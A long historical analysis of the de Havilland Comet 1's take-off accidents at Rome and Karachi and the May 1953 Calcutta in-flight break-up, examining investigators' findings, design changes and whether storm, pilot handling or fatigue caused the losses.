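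Pentland made the mistake weeks after an expert had warned him about it, so ignorance of the danger is a poor explanation. That makes it more likely that the aircraft made the mistake hard to avoid. One could also argue that the briefing makes Pentland more to blame, because he knew about the danger. This is one pilot, and an inexperienced one, so the evidence that the aircraft contributed is only suggestive.

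The briefing may have helped Pentland make the right recovery. Foote thought his engines had lost power and closed the throttles, whereas Pentland apparently recognised that the nose was too high, kept the power on and lowered the nose. He may have known exactly what to do and lacked only a way to tell early enough that he needed to do it.

At night a pilot's sense of balance is a poor guide to the angle of the aircraft's nose, because the body cannot tell gravity from acceleration. When the aircraft gathers speed, the seat pushes the pilot forward as well as up, and in the dark this feels like being tilted back. The Australian Department of Civil Aviation explained this elsewhere in the same issue, in an article based on the work of Captain P. P. Cocquyt, chief pilot of the Belgian airline Sabena.

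The article did not mention the Comet, but the effect could have been important there. The apparent tilt is roughly the real nose-up angle plus an angle produced by the acceleration:

apparent tilt = fuselage incidence + arctan(acceleration / g)

Suppose, as in the earlier illustration for Rome, that drag and friction total 8,000 lb with the nose at 3 degrees and 16,000 lb with it at 9. At the weight of Pentland's aircraft, the acceleration is about 0.10 g in the first case and 0.035 g in the second. This acceleration makes the pilot feel tilted back by an extra 6 degrees and 2 degrees respectively, for totals of 9 and 11. The nose has risen by 6 degrees but feels only 2 degrees higher, because the extra drag has removed most of the acceleration.

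### The Australian comment of October 1953

In a comment added to its summary of the Karachi accident, the Australian Department of Civil Aviation accepted that both accidents were "due to pilot error". But it said that two such similar accidents in so short a time must raise the question of whether the Comet's handling on take-off allowed "dangerous attitudes to be assumed too easily".

This step was important because the Department did not have to clear the pilots first. It accepted that both captains had made a mistake and asked why they had made the same one. Only three months earlier, it had published the first *Aviation Safety Digest* (1953), with a summary of the Rome accident. Brown's report contained all the facts that made the question reasonable, but the Department asked it only after a second crash.

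The Department was less careful to distinguish the accidents. It wrote that "on each occasion" the captain had failed to appreciate the excessive nose-up attitude, which was Brown's wording for Foote. But the Pakistani court had said that Pentland did appear to realise it, and the Department had reported this on the previous page. Applying the Rome finding to both pilots hid the useful clue that a pilot could recognise the problem and still run out of runway.

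The same issue also describes a Lockheed Super Constellation, a large propeller airliner, that made an emergency landing in Nevada in December 1952 after gear teeth failed in two of its engines. Other engines of the same model had failed in similar ways. The Department suggested design, manufacture and inspection as reasons, and reported that the makers were already modifying the gears to spread the load. Design was therefore among the first explanations for the repeated gear failures, whereas in the Comet accidents it came up only after everyone had accepted pilot error.

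To explain why the nose rose too high, the Department pointed first to military jets, whose pilots often took off with the nose well up. A fighter has enough thrust for its weight to climb out of this high-drag position. The Comet did not have that much power, and beyond a critical angle its engines could not accelerate it away from the ground. A take-off technique learned from military jets could therefore be dangerous in a Comet.

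The Department also reported a view that the powered controls were to blame. Because they lacked feel, a pilot who could see nothing outside might move the column too far without noticing. The Department thought powered controls were "here to stay", so it proposed an "attitude indicator" to show the pilot when he was approaching the critical angle, and training in the use of controls that gave no natural feedback.

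It treated the critical angle it had identified as a fixed property of the aircraft and discussed ways to keep pilots below it, but did not propose a new wing. This was sensible in part, since an indicator would have given Foote and Pentland the information they lacked. But the wing would still have stalled whenever a pilot raised the nose too far.

### BOAC's new take-off procedure

Duffey recalled that BOAC quickly introduced an instruction to keep the nosewheel down until V2 and to allow another 1,000 feet. His account in Flight Safety Australia gives no exact date.

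Crews now normally reach V2 after leaving the ground, and the American rules require the aircraft to reach it by 35 feet up. Holding the nosewheel down until V2 therefore keeps the aircraft on the runway longer than it needs to be. On the rough figures used for Rome, an extra 1,000 feet at the end of a run adds 10 or 11 knots, which gives the wing more lift to spare when the nose comes up.

The new procedure could make the Comet safer at once, but it reduced the load the aircraft could carry from short runways. On a long runway, it made almost no difference. At Karachi, the aircraft already weighed as much as the runway and its sand strip allowed, so a takeoff run 1,000 feet longer would have required a lighter load. If the run grows with the square of the weight, a crew would have had to remove about 7,000 lb, more than two-thirds of the weight of the passengers, baggage and freight on Foote's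 flight.

The date matters for John Profumo's argument, recorded in Hansard, that Rome was the only accident of its kind under the old technique. But the technique Pentland should have used at Karachi, with the nosewheel just clear of the runway, looks very much like the old one, which would make Karachi a second such accident.

Profumo may have been counting only British aircraft, since he had just said that Karachi was outside his minister's jurisdiction. BOAC may also have made the first of its three changes before March 1953, while the Canadian crew still used the earlier method. In that case BOAC had already decided that the technique needed changing when Pentland took off, which raises the question of whether anybody told him. Neither possibility helps Profumo's argument much, because an accident to a Canadian crew is equally good evidence of how easily pilots could raise a Comet's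 nose too far.

### How the new leading edge worked

De Havilland dealt with the other half of the problem by bending the front edge of the wing downwards, a change engineers call a droop.

When a wing meets the air at a large angle, the air divides slightly below the front edge. The air that goes over the top speeds up as it turns sharply round the nose of the wing, and its pressure falls steeply. Further back, it slows down and its pressure rises again. The air closest to the metal has already lost energy to friction. If the pressure rises too fast, this air stops flowing backwards and breaks away from the surface, and the wing stalls.

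A drooped leading edge points more directly into air arriving from below, so the air turns less sharply around it. The pressure falls less there and has to rise less further back along the wing. The air can therefore follow the surface at larger angles of attack before it breaks away.

The old wing partly stalled before the tail could touch the runway. The new drooped leading edge was meant to keep the wing working beyond 11½ degrees, so that the tail would touch the runway and stop the nose rising before the wing stalled. A Comet with this edge should then have been able to take off with its tail right down without coming close to a stall. A pilot could still raise the nose too far and use more runway than he should, but the aircraft would fly.

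The company also added wing fences, thin upright plates that control the air moving sideways along the wing. The engines may also have been part of the problem. Later work found that their intakes, in the front of the wing, took in air less efficiently at high nose angles. Foote may therefore have been partly right to feel that he had lost thrust, even though his engines were running normally.

The idea was already familiar in early 1953. *Leading‐Edge Flaps and Variable Camber* (1953), published in the journal Aircraft Engineering a month before the Karachi accident, reviewed research since 1945. It began with photographs of the Handley Page Victor, a new British bomber whose wings appeared to have flaps on the front edge that hinged downwards. These did much the same job as a droop, but the pilot could retract them for cruising.

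Unlike the slats that de Havilland had dropped from the prototype, a fixed droop had no moving parts, so it could not jam or open on one side only. But it had to stay down for the whole flight. At cruising speed, a wing meets the air at a small angle, so a front edge shaped for a large angle points too low and adds drag. Simons describes the loss of cruising speed as small. But de Havilland sold the aircraft on speed, and the droop slowed every flight to protect against a mistake that most crews never made.

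The trial was cheap. Flight Safety Australia quotes Simons as saying that engineers built the new edge onto the prototype with wooden frames and wood screws. It worked well and became standard. De Havilland had little reason to reshape the wing after the Rome accident while the official explanation was that the captain had misjudged the angle of the aircraft's nose. Neither the cost of an experiment nor a lack of theory explains the delay.

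### When de Havilland changed the wing

The published accounts do not give a firm date for the new leading edge. Smithsonian magazine mentions the revised pilot instructions and the new leading edges before it describes the Calcutta crash of 2 May 1953, and says that they solved the problem. If that order is chronological, de Havilland had 60 days to find the fault, test a cure and fit it. Testing a wooden edge on one prototype would have been possible in that time, but converting a fleet flying passengers across three continents would have been much harder. The magazine may instead have been finishing the story of the take-off accidents before starting the next one.

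Australian Aviation also attributes the change to the investigation of both accidents, which puts the decision after 3 March 1953, but it gives no exact date. The Australian comment of October 1953 still treated the problem as unsolved, but this is only weak evidence that the new wing did not yet exist, because the Department was working from a press release on the other side of the world.

The clearest evidence that Comets were fitted with the new leading edge dates from after June 1954, when a Comet cabin failed in a test tank. De Havilland then began rebuilding Comets with thicker metal around the windows and doors, and drooped the leading edges as part of the same programme. At least some aircraft therefore received the new edge more than a year after Karachi. De Havilland most likely tried and adopted the shape in 1953 and fitted it over a longer period.

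| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before 3 March 1953 | Cunningham reportedly briefs Pentland on Rome | Warns the pilot, but gives him no new way to judge the angle |
| Probably March 1953 | BOAC tells crews to keep the nosewheel down until V2 | Gives the nose less time to rise too far |
| October 1953 | Australian Department of Civil Aviation suggests an attitude indicator and training | Would help the pilot notice and control the angle |
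| After 3 March 1953, probably that year | De Havilland tries the drooped edge on the prototype and adopts it | Lets the wing work at a higher angle |
| After June 1954 | De Havilland droops the edges of Comets during their rebuilding | Extends the change to aircraft already built |

No Comet had another accident of this kind between Karachi and the withdrawal of the fleet in April 1954. BOAC's aircraft had flown almost 25,000 hours by then, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report. This suggests the remedies worked, but it does not show how much was due to the change to the wing and how much to the procedure. If many of those aircraft still had the old leading edge, the improvement was mostly due to the procedure.

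### Take-off tests with the nose too high

Duffey claims in Flight Safety Australia that new aircraft now have to pass take-off tests with the nose raised too far, and current American rules largely support this.

The main test measures the minimum unstick speed, or VMU. The American rule, reprinted in LegalFix's *Section 25.107*, defines it as the speed at and above which an aircraft can "safely lift off the ground, and continue the takeoff". Test pilots usually find it by raising the nose early and holding it very high, sometimes with the tail touching the runway, until the aircraft flies. *Report from the Flight Test Harmonization Working Group*, written for the American regulator, the FAA, explains that airlines must use takeoff speeds that make the aircraft lift off above this minimum.

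Manufacturers also fly what testers call abused take-offs, in which the pilot deliberately makes a plausible mistake. The Flight Test Safety Database's *AEO Takeoff, Abused* lists several for an aircraft with all its engines working. In one, the pilot starts raising the nose at 7 per cent or 10 knots below the normal speed, whichever is the smaller reduction, and the take-off distance may grow by no more than 1 per cent. In others, the pilot raises the nose too quickly or 2 degrees too high. The database lists a stall on take-off among the dangers of the test.

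The 2-degree test might have missed the Comet's fault, depending on exactly where the stall began. Two degrees above the Comet's normal lift-off angle would have been 8 to 8½ degrees, just short of the 9 at which de Havilland had found the wing partly stalled. A test of the minimum unstick speed would have been much more likely to expose the fault, because the pilot would have kept raising the nose towards the limit at 11½ degrees and the aircraft would have had difficulty leaving the ground.

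It is harder to establish whether regulators introduced these tests because of the Comet. David Davies, who knew the fault well, is a plausible link. FlightGlobal describes him as Britain's chief civil certification test pilot from 1949 and as instrumental in drafting the handling requirements for jets. He had missed the Comet 1's take-off stall and still regretted it decades later. According to the C&E Museum recollection, he also flew later Comets for the Air Registration Board in November and December 1955.

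Beard and Takahashi (2017), in *(Un)controlled Flight into Terrain*, found that American take-off climb rules typically changed after high-profile crashes. Duffey's phrase "as a result of this accident" is therefore reasonable, but it probably attributes too much to the Rome accident alone. That accident killed nobody, and de Havilland changed the wing only after Karachi.

The Air Registration Board could have asked for such a test in 1951 without a new rule, because its published requirements were only a minimum. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report notes that manufacturers developing a new type often had to meet, or chose to meet, stricter ones. But someone would first have had to think of an airline pilot pulling the nose up that far. Davies apparently had not thought of it, and Cunningham may not have either.

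The Flight Safety Foundation's *Learning From All Operations* (2022) describes almost the opposite fault in a modern aircraft. Its nose could not rise as fast as the take-off calculations assumed, whatever the pilots did, so it used more runway and cleared obstacles by less than it should have. The problem dated back to certification. The cockpit had no instrument to show the rate, and crews had come to see the slow rise as normal because the aircraft had always behaved this way.

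## The Calcutta break-up of May 1953 and the storm finding

The third Comet accident had little in common with the first two. On 2 May 1953, a year to the day after the first scheduled service, BOAC's G-ALYV took off normally from Calcutta's Dum Dum airport, flew into a thunderstorm and broke up in the air, killing all 43 people aboard. An Indian court concluded 24 days later that overstressing had broken the aircraft, and blamed either the gusts in the storm or the pilot's handling. It also asked for more work on the wreckage and the controls.

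### The six-minute flight

G-ALYV was flying from Singapore to London via Bangkok and Rangoon. It reached Calcutta about two hours late, and ten passengers boarded there. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, Captain Haddon had 589 hours on Comets and his first officer 261, which was a lot for an aircraft only a year in service. Haddon also knew the route well and had flown in similar weather, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a review of the Comet accidents. Inexperience, which the Pakistani court had been able to cite in Pentland's case at Karachi, could not explain the Calcutta accident.

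In spring, Bengal has violent afternoon squalls called nor'westers. Before take-off, Haddon had all the weather and traffic information he needed, including a warning of a thunder-squall. The controllers knew about the storm too, but did not think it looked severe enough to restrict flying.

The Comet took off from runway 19L, which points roughly south, so it had to turn north-west for Delhi. According to Aviation Safety Network, controllers cleared Haddon to climb under visual flight rules and asked him to report passing 7,500 feet. Under these rules, a pilot avoids cloud and other aircraft by looking out. It is unclear from the clearance whether Haddon meant to go round the storm or whether it caught him sooner than he expected. A few minutes after take-off, the crew sent a routine message that they were climbing on track, and BOAC heard nothing more.

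The flight lasted six minutes, from take-off at 16:29 to the crash at 16:35. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives gives this take-off time, as did BOAC on the day, according to The Times of India's *Delhi-Bound B.O.A.C. with 42 Persons Aboard Missing* (1953). The Royal Aircraft Establishment's *Press Visit to R.A.E* (1954), a note for journalists, puts the crash at 11:05 Greenwich time, which was 16:35 in India. Aviation Safety Network also gives 16:35 for the crash, but its take-off time of 15:29 is almost certainly an hour too early, because an aircraft that left then would have been nearly half-way to Delhi by 16:35.

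The height of the break-up is less certain. The FAA describes the Comet as climbing to 7,500 feet, but that was only the height at which Haddon had to report. The British aviation minister, Alan Lennox-Boyd, told the Commons two days later that the aircraft had been well below 10,000 feet, according to Hansard (1953). Sources put the wreck 20 to 30 miles from the airport. If the distance was 24 miles, as the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reports, the Comet had averaged 240 miles per hour, including the take-off run, so it must have been flying faster than that by the end.

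### Witnesses and wreckage

The main wreckage fell into a dry watercourse near the village of Jugalgari. A 14-year-old boy was in his garden about half a mile away, picking up mangoes that the storm had blown down. He saw a blinding flash of lightning and then a bright red flash across the sky. As he ran for the house, he looked up and saw what seemed to be an aircraft without wings, flying low over the trees with flashes and explosions coming from it. It turned right and dived into the watercourse in a ball of fire.

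Other villagers described a huge fiery boulder coming out of the black clouds. The fire burned for hours in the rain, and the villagers threw baskets of earth on it without much effect. The local police received reports from three villages and recorded three separate crashes. The storm had cut the communication lines, so the police could not get word to Calcutta until the next morning.

A reporter from The Statesman reached the site about 18 hours after the crash. His story survives in a collection of cuttings, along with the one from The Times of India. Much of the debris lay within 200 yards of the main wreckage, with the tail about 150 yards away, but pieces of the wings fell over a much wider area. The Royal Aircraft Establishment later said the search area covered many square miles.

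This scatter is the best evidence that the Comet broke up in flight, since the wings of an aircraft that hits the ground whole would not be found miles back from the rest of the wreckage. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives describes the aircraft as disintegrating on impact, but this conflicts with the court's finding, reproduced on the same page, that the structure failed in the air.

The court found no sign of lightning damage and concluded that the Comet's structure had failed first and caused the fire. This is plausible, because the Comet carried much of its fuel inside the wings, and a wing tearing off would have released that fuel close to hot engines. The boy's account might suggest that lightning started the fire and the fire then destroyed the aircraft, but a witness on the ground would probably have noticed the fire before he could see that anything was missing.

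### What the court could examine in 24 days

The Indian government ordered a public inquiry, conducted by N. S. Lokur, who reported on 26 May. The Indian procedure was better in this respect than the Rome investigation, which was held in private.

The inquiry was also very quick. On 4 May a British MP, Mr Langford-Holt, asked Lennox-Boyd to urge haste on the Indians, because delay would be "a disservice to the country, the manufacturers and the public in general". Lennox-Boyd was sure they would bear this in mind. He also told the House that BOAC's Comets were still flying on all routes, according to Hansard. There was good reason to hurry, since any fault in the type would endanger passengers every day the inquiry continued, but an inquiry can finish soonest by settling on a cause that needs no laboratory work.

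Conditions at the site made the work harder. Somebody had looted the mailbags during the first night, although village watchmen were guarding the wreck. Heavy rain turned the road to mud, and for a time only bullock carts could get through. Searchers were still finding bodies under the wreckage on 5 May, which left about three weeks to inspect the pieces, hear the evidence and write the report.

The court had expert help. An Indian inspector of accidents flew to Calcutta the day after the crash. By 5 May two de Havilland representatives, a British accident inspector and an engineer from BOAC's Comet fleet had arrived. BOAC's chief meteorologist and a design surveyor from the Air Registration Board were expected soon after. Apart from the two inspectors, all of them worked for organisations that had built, approved or operated the aircraft. This was hard to avoid, because few others knew how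 such a new type worked.

Inspectors examining the wreckage at the site found no sign of sabotage, lightning damage, faulty workmanship, defective material or engine failure. Each of these would have been a fault in this one aircraft or something done to it, so, as at Rome, finding none of them could not rule out a design fault. The pieces were also burnt and scattered across fields, which limited what inspectors could learn from them. The court's finding that inspectors had seen no such defect therefore did not prove that none existed.

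### Overstressing by gusts or by the pilot

The court gave the probable cause as "structural failure of the airframe during flight through a thundersquall". In its opinion, the failure was due to overstressing that resulted from either "severe gusts encountered in the thundersquall" or "overcontrolling or loss of control ...". The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report on the later accidents and Aviation Safety Network both quote the finding in almost identical words.

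A gust overstresses a wing by suddenly changing the angle at which it meets the air. If this angle is measured from the position in which the wing gives no lift, lift is roughly proportional to it. In level flight, where lift had been equal to weight, a rising gust changes the load as follows:

load / weight = 1 + (gust speed / airspeed) / normal angle

The angle is in radians, and one radian is about 57 degrees. Suppose a Comet at 250 knots (422 feet per second) needs an angle of 4 degrees to support its weight. A gust rising at 50 feet per second adds another 6.8 degrees, so the wing has to carry 2.7 times the aircraft's weight. If the aircraft then meets air sinking at the same speed, the angle becomes negative and the air pushes the wing down with a force of 0.7 times the weight. In a thunderstorm, these two loads can come within seconds of each other.

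Airliners today must withstand loads of at least 2.5 times their weight without lasting damage, and 3.75 times without breaking. On the figures above, a gust of about 80 feet per second would reach the higher limit, if the wing did not stall first. Real gusts usually build up over some distance and the aircraft starts to rise with them, which reduces the load. The extra load grows with airspeed, so pilots slow down in rough air. But if they slow down too much, a gust can stall the wing.

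A pilot can produce the same load without a gust by pulling back on the column. To reach 3.75 times the aircraft's weight at 250 knots, he would have to curve the flight path upwards at about 12 degrees per second. No airline pilot would do this in calm air. In a storm, though, the nose may drop suddenly and the aircraft may gain speed in the dive, and the pilot may have only a few seconds to pull out before hitting the ground. At 350 knots, the same movement of the tail surfaces produces about twice as much force as at 250.

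Overcontrolling also differs from loss of control. A pilot who overcontrols is still flying the aircraft but moves the controls too much. If Haddon lost control, the storm may have thrown the Comet into a dive he could not stop, and its speed or the attempted recovery may then have broken it. The court combined the two in its second alternative, so even choosing that one would not have established whether Haddon had done anything wrong.

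Control feel matters more here than at Rome. At 250 knots, a given movement of the tail surfaces produces about five times as much force as at 112 knots, the speed at which Foote lifted off. If the Comet 1's spring gave the same resistance at any speed, as Duffey remembered, the column would have felt no heavier. A pilot used to older aircraft could then have overstressed the Comet with a pull that felt ordinary.

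The gusts and the pilot could also have broken the aircraft together. If a gust had already raised the load to 2.7 times the aircraft's weight, an extra load about equal to its weight would have broken it. A pull that slightly more than doubled the load in calm air would have been enough. In that case, neither the gust nor the pull would have broken the Comet alone, and the court would have been wrong to present them as alternatives, "either" one "or" the other.

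Nobody knew how large the load had been, either. The Royal Aircraft Establishment had developed an instrument that counted gusts and graded them by severity, and had used it to survey British air routes. By early 1954 the Establishment had just perfected a version that could stay permanently in each aircraft. A surviving gust record from G-ALYV might have shown whether the load exceeded the Comet's designed strength. Without one, the court had to infer overstressing from the storm and the broken structure. But a storm could also break a structure that was weaker than its designers believed, with a smaller load. To distinguish an excessive load from a weak structure, investigators needed to know which part had failed first and how strong it had been.

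### Why the storm was a reasonable explanation

There was certainly a storm near the crash site. It had blown fruit off the trees and cut the communication lines, and witnesses saw the burning aircraft fall through it. Lennox-Boyd also reported heavy turbulence, thunder and dust storms. When an aircraft enters a violent storm in good order and breaks up, it is reasonable to suspect the storm.

The explanation also fitted what engineers already knew about gusts and wings, since G-ALYV was flying fairly low in the tropics, where turbulence is worst. The aircraft was fairly new, and its cabin was designed for much greater pressures than it would have experienced at that height, so investigators did not suspect fatigue there.

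The court also had no other break-up to compare with this one. At Rome and Karachi, the aircraft had stayed in one piece until they hit something, so neither accident gave any reason to think that a Comet might break up in flight. If another Comet had already broken up in clear weather, the storm would have looked like a less convincing explanation.

The explanation was weakest on the severity of the storm. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report describes it as a tropical storm of "exceptional severity", yet before the flight nobody had thought it bad enough to keep a Comet on the ground. Both judgements could be right, because forecasters cannot see every gust and a squall can grow quickly. But the damage on the ground is evidence of strong wind near the surface, not of a violent vertical gust several thousand feet up. If people judged the storm exceptional partly because it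 had broken an airliner, they could not then use its severity to show that the airliner had been strong enough.

In March 1954 the Air Safety Board, which advised the British minister, thought the storm completely accounted for the Calcutta break-up "if the aircraft is supposed to have encountered a gust of very great severity". The Board added that such a gust would have broken any other aircraft. It did not mention the other possible cause the court had given, the pilot.

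### The recommendations and what followed

The court asked for a fuller examination of the wreckage to find which part broke first, known as the primary failure, and to decide whether the Comet's structure needed changing. It also recommended that "consideration should be given" to modifying the Comet's flying characteristics so that the pilot could better feel the loads on the control surfaces. The FAA lists no recommendation about avoiding storms.

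Both recommendations were about the Comet, which is surprising from a court that had just blamed a storm. If Lokur had been sure that the gusts would have broken any aircraft, the obvious advice would have been to fly round them. The court apparently thought that the storm explained the accident but that a weak part or light controls might have contributed. Brown's finding on Rome, as summarised in Australia, had recommended nothing about the aircraft, but the Indian court left the question of design open and asked somebody else to answer it.

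The British followed the recommendation on the wreckage. Much of it went by air to the RAE at Farnborough, and Indian officials sent more parts later on request. The RAE spent several months laying them out in a hangar in the shape of the aircraft. By 20 January 1954, nearly eight months after the court reported and ten days after another Comet broke up near Elba, it had worked out the order in which the main parts broke away, but not why. It still thought that either some event had put the Comet into a very abnormal condition of flight, or the weather had been severe enough to break any aeroplane.

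The decision on structural changes depended on this work. The history of the Comet in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report mentions no structural change made because of Calcutta, and de Havilland ran its cabin tests of July 1953 for a different reason. A wider review began only after another 35 people died in the Elba accident. BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board then set up a committee under C. Abell, BOAC's deputy operations director for engineering. It considered whether gusts could cause abnormally high loads, and surveyed every part of the structure that past experience made suspect. This was close to what the Indian court had wanted.

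The British government treated the Calcutta inquiry as finished. According to Hansard, when John Profumo refused to extend Cohen's inquiry to Calcutta, he pointed out that Britain had accepted and published the Indian report. But accepting the report should have meant accepting that the Indian investigators did not know which part had failed first.

It is harder to find out what happened about control feel. Abell's committee examined the flying controls for possible malfunctions in the hydraulic units and linkages. That would not have dealt with the court's concern, because controls that worked as designed could still give the pilot too little feel. The Australian Department of Civil Aviation was still discussing the lack of feel in October 1953. The court seems to have had in mind the kind of artificial feel that Duffey described on the Comet 4, but that model entered airline service only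 in 1958, about five years after the recommendation. De Havilland may have improved the Comet 1's controls before then, but the main accounts of its accidents do not mention it.

Nor is there any clear sign that the Calcutta accident changed BOAC's rules on flying near storms. Airliners of 1953 generally had no weather radar, so a pilot in cloud had to rely on forecasts, reports from other crews and what he had seen before entering it. The Australian pilots' bulletin Aviation Safety Digest (1957) explained why this could fail. A thunderstorm contains separate cells, one to five miles across, and turbulence is worst in and around those that are still growing or at their peak. An aircraft flying at 250 knots takes between 13 seconds and about a minute to cross one. The bulletin warned that the greatest turbulence may come before any lightning or thunder, so a pilot who steered away from the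 flashes could still fly into the worst of it.

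## Whether the storm finding on Calcutta was right

Many accounts of the Comet count G-ALYV, the Calcutta aircraft, as the first lost to cabin fatigue. The FAA comes close to this view, saying that the cabins of the Calcutta, Elba and Naples aircraft wore out at the window corners far sooner than de Havilland expected. But it adds that the official cause at Calcutta "has never been anything other than the storm". *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* (2017), an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, correctly lists the three together as in-flight break-ups, but they may not have broken up for the same reason.

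The cause of the second break-up is well established. G-ALYP broke up near Elba on 10 January 1954 while climbing through about 27,000 feet in good weather. After G-ALYY broke up near Naples on 8 April, the RAE put a third Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin until the metal failed at a window corner. The RAE then found signs of fatigue beside a small window in the roof of the Elba aircraft. Lord Cohen's inquiry concluded that fatigue had burst the Elba cabin. The Naples wreck lay too deep for much of it to be recovered, but Cohen attributed that accident to the same cause.

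### The order in which the Calcutta aircraft broke up

The best evidence on Calcutta is the wreckage that the Indian authorities sent to Farnborough. According to the Royal Aircraft Establishment press note of 20 January 1954, investigators mapped where every part had fallen. Pieces that leave an aircraft first tend to land furthest back along its track, so the map suggested an order of failure. Wind can carry light pieces a long way, especially in a storm, but the investigators also had scratches, dents and paint marks from parts striking each other. Blistered paint and smoke marks helped show which parts had separated before the fire.

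Investigators concluded that the tailplanes, the small horizontal surfaces on either side of the tail, had failed first, one after the other. One wing failed shortly afterwards, then the other. The RAE dismissed lightning and explosion as causes and found that the fire had started after the structure failed. It had found no structural weakness in the aircraft.

The Elba aircraft broke up in a different order from the Calcutta one. Its cabin burst first, near the front of the wing, and the rear of the body fell into the sea with the tail still attached. Pieces of cabin wall hit the wings and left paint on them, which showed that the wings were still whole when the cabin burst. If the Calcutta cabin had burst first, the investigators should have found similar marks, and there would be no obvious reason for the tailplanes to come off before the wings. Fire gutted the main wreckage and may have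 destroyed some marks, but pieces of the wings had fallen well away from it.

Losing the tailplanes could also explain losing the wings. An airliner's tail normally pushes down a little to stop the nose from dropping. Without it, the aircraft pitches violently nose-down and the air pushes down on the wings, which are designed to bear less load in that direction. The outer wings of the Elba aircraft broke downwards after it lost its tail and rear fuselage.

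A tail-first failure does not fit the simplest version of the storm explanation very well. A rising gust puts most of its load on the wings, so one would expect a wing to break first. If a tailplane broke first, the pilot may have been pulling hard to recover from a dive, or the tail may have been weaker than it should have been. Some accident databases also report that the main beams of both elevators, the hinged rear parts of the tailplanes, failed under a heavy downward load, perhaps during a pull-up. This would support the Indian court's second alternative, overcontrolling or loss of control, because pulling back on the column pushes the tail down. But the databases give no clear source for this detail, and the press note gives only the order in which the parts broke.

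The note also described the accident as having "probably nothing to do with fatigue", but this does not show that anyone had considered fatigue in the cabin. The RAE was explaining fatigue to journalists as something that gusts produced. Its examples were wings, joints and tailplanes, and it did not mention cabin pressure. Cohen's technical assessors later wrote that the RAE's work on the Comet before April 1954 had dealt only with fatigue in the wings. The order of failure is better evidence because it was worked out from the wreckage and did not depend on which causes the RAE had in mind.

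### The pressure in the cabin

Cabin fatigue is also unlikely because the aircraft was flying so low. The pumps could keep the cabin at ground-level pressure at most, so the load on it could not exceed the difference between the pressure at the ground and the pressure outside. As an estimate, using standard air pressures in pounds per square inch:

greatest difference at 7,500 feet = 14.7 − 11.1 = 3.6

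This is 43 per cent of the working pressure of 8.25 lb. The exact height of the break-up is unknown, but the British minister put the aircraft well below 10,000 feet. At 10,000 feet, the same calculation gives 4.6 lb, or 56 per cent. The real figures were probably lower, because cabin pressure normally falls somewhat during a climb. At 27,000 feet, by contrast, the outside pressure is only about 5 lb, so the Elba cabin could already have been at its full working pressure.

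| | Calcutta | Elba | Naples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time after take-off | No more than 6 minutes | About 20 minutes | About 38 minutes |
| Height | Below 10,000 feet | About 27,000 feet | About 35,000 feet |
| Greatest likely pressure difference | 3.6 lb at 7,500 feet (estimate) | 8.25 lb | 8.25 lb |
| Flying hours | 1,649 | 3,681 | 2,704 |
| Pressurised flights | 530–580 (estimate) | 1,290 | 900 |
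| First part to fail | A tailplane | The cabin | Unknown |

The storm could have added to the load on the cabin, but probably not enough. The RAE estimated the stress at a window corner of G-ALYU at 43,000 lb per square inch under full pressure, plus 2,700 lb from other known loads in flight. At 3.6 lb of pressure, the stress from pressure falls to about 19,000 lb per square inch. The storm would have had to add about 24,000 lb to match the corner's stress on every normal cruise. That is about nine times the RAE's allowance for other loads, and a storm severe enough to add that much would probably have broken the wings or tail first.

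A cabin can fail at a lower pressure than it has already survived. The Naples aircraft passed a proving test at 11 lb in February 1954 and broke up 52 days later at no more than about its working pressure, but cracks could grow during the flights it made in between. G-ALYV had flown in from Rangoon the same day, presumably at cruising height and with its cabin close to full pressure. The cabin would have had to weaken very suddenly to burst at less than half that pressure on the next take-off.

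### The number of flights

The cabin of G-ALYV was also relatively young. Aviation Safety Network gives the aircraft's flying time as 1,649 hours but doesn't give its number of flights, which can be estimated from other Comets. The Elba aircraft averaged 2.9 hours per pressurised flight and the Naples aircraft 3.0. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report gives a round figure of 800 flights in 2,500 hours, or 3.1 hours per flight. At these rates, G-ALYV would have made between 530 and 580 flights.

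The number of flights is weaker evidence than the pressure because fatigue lives vary widely. The cabin tested in the tank lasted about 3,060 real and simulated flights, between five and six times the estimate for G-ALYV, the Calcutta aircraft. Among the tank, Elba and Naples cabins, the longest life was about three times the shortest, which did not surprise P. B. Walker, head of the RAE's structures department. With Calcutta included, the ratio would still be below 6 to 1, well within the expected scatter of at least 9 to 1.

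Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, thought it improbable that two cabins would fail as early as about 1,000 flights if 3,000 was a fair average. He could not suggest another cause, and Cohen accepted fatigue as the cause. A third such failure, at about 550 flights, would have strengthened Tye's objection.

Together with the order of failure, the timing makes cabin fatigue a poor explanation of the Calcutta accident. A cabin weakened by fatigue is most likely to burst near the top of a climb or in the cruise, when the pressure on it is greatest. G-ALYV was at low altitude, where that pressure was low, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if its cabin had burst by itself during the few minutes the aircraft was in a thunderstorm.

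### Duffey's cracked tailplanes

None of this rules out fatigue in the tail. Duffey told Flight Safety Australia that he saw mechanics at BOAC's Heathrow hangar changing the tailplanes because of premature cracking, during a routine inspection called Check 4. He also recalled that the first piece in the trail of wreckage near Calcutta was a tailplane, which agrees with the RAE's order of failure. Duffey thought this should have grounded the Comet even without the accidents near Italy.

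If he was right about the cracks, the storm finding could be true but seriously incomplete. A cracked tailplane might break under a gust or a pull on the controls that a sound one would survive. The storm would then have triggered the accident, but a weakness that other Comets shared would have made it possible. This would be a third fault in the type, besides the take-off stall and the cabin fatigue, and strengthening the windows would not have corrected it.

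There is some evidence against this. During its 1954 investigation the RAE tested the strength of the Comet's tailplane and found it structurally sound, according to an outline in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report. The outline does not give the age or history of the tailplane tested, so the result may be weak evidence about one that had flown 1,649 hours. The RAE also had much of the Calcutta wreckage in its hangar for months and found no structural weakness in it. An old fatigue crack often has a recognisable surface, but Cohen's assessors warned that the signs are less distinct when metal fails after relatively few heavy loads.

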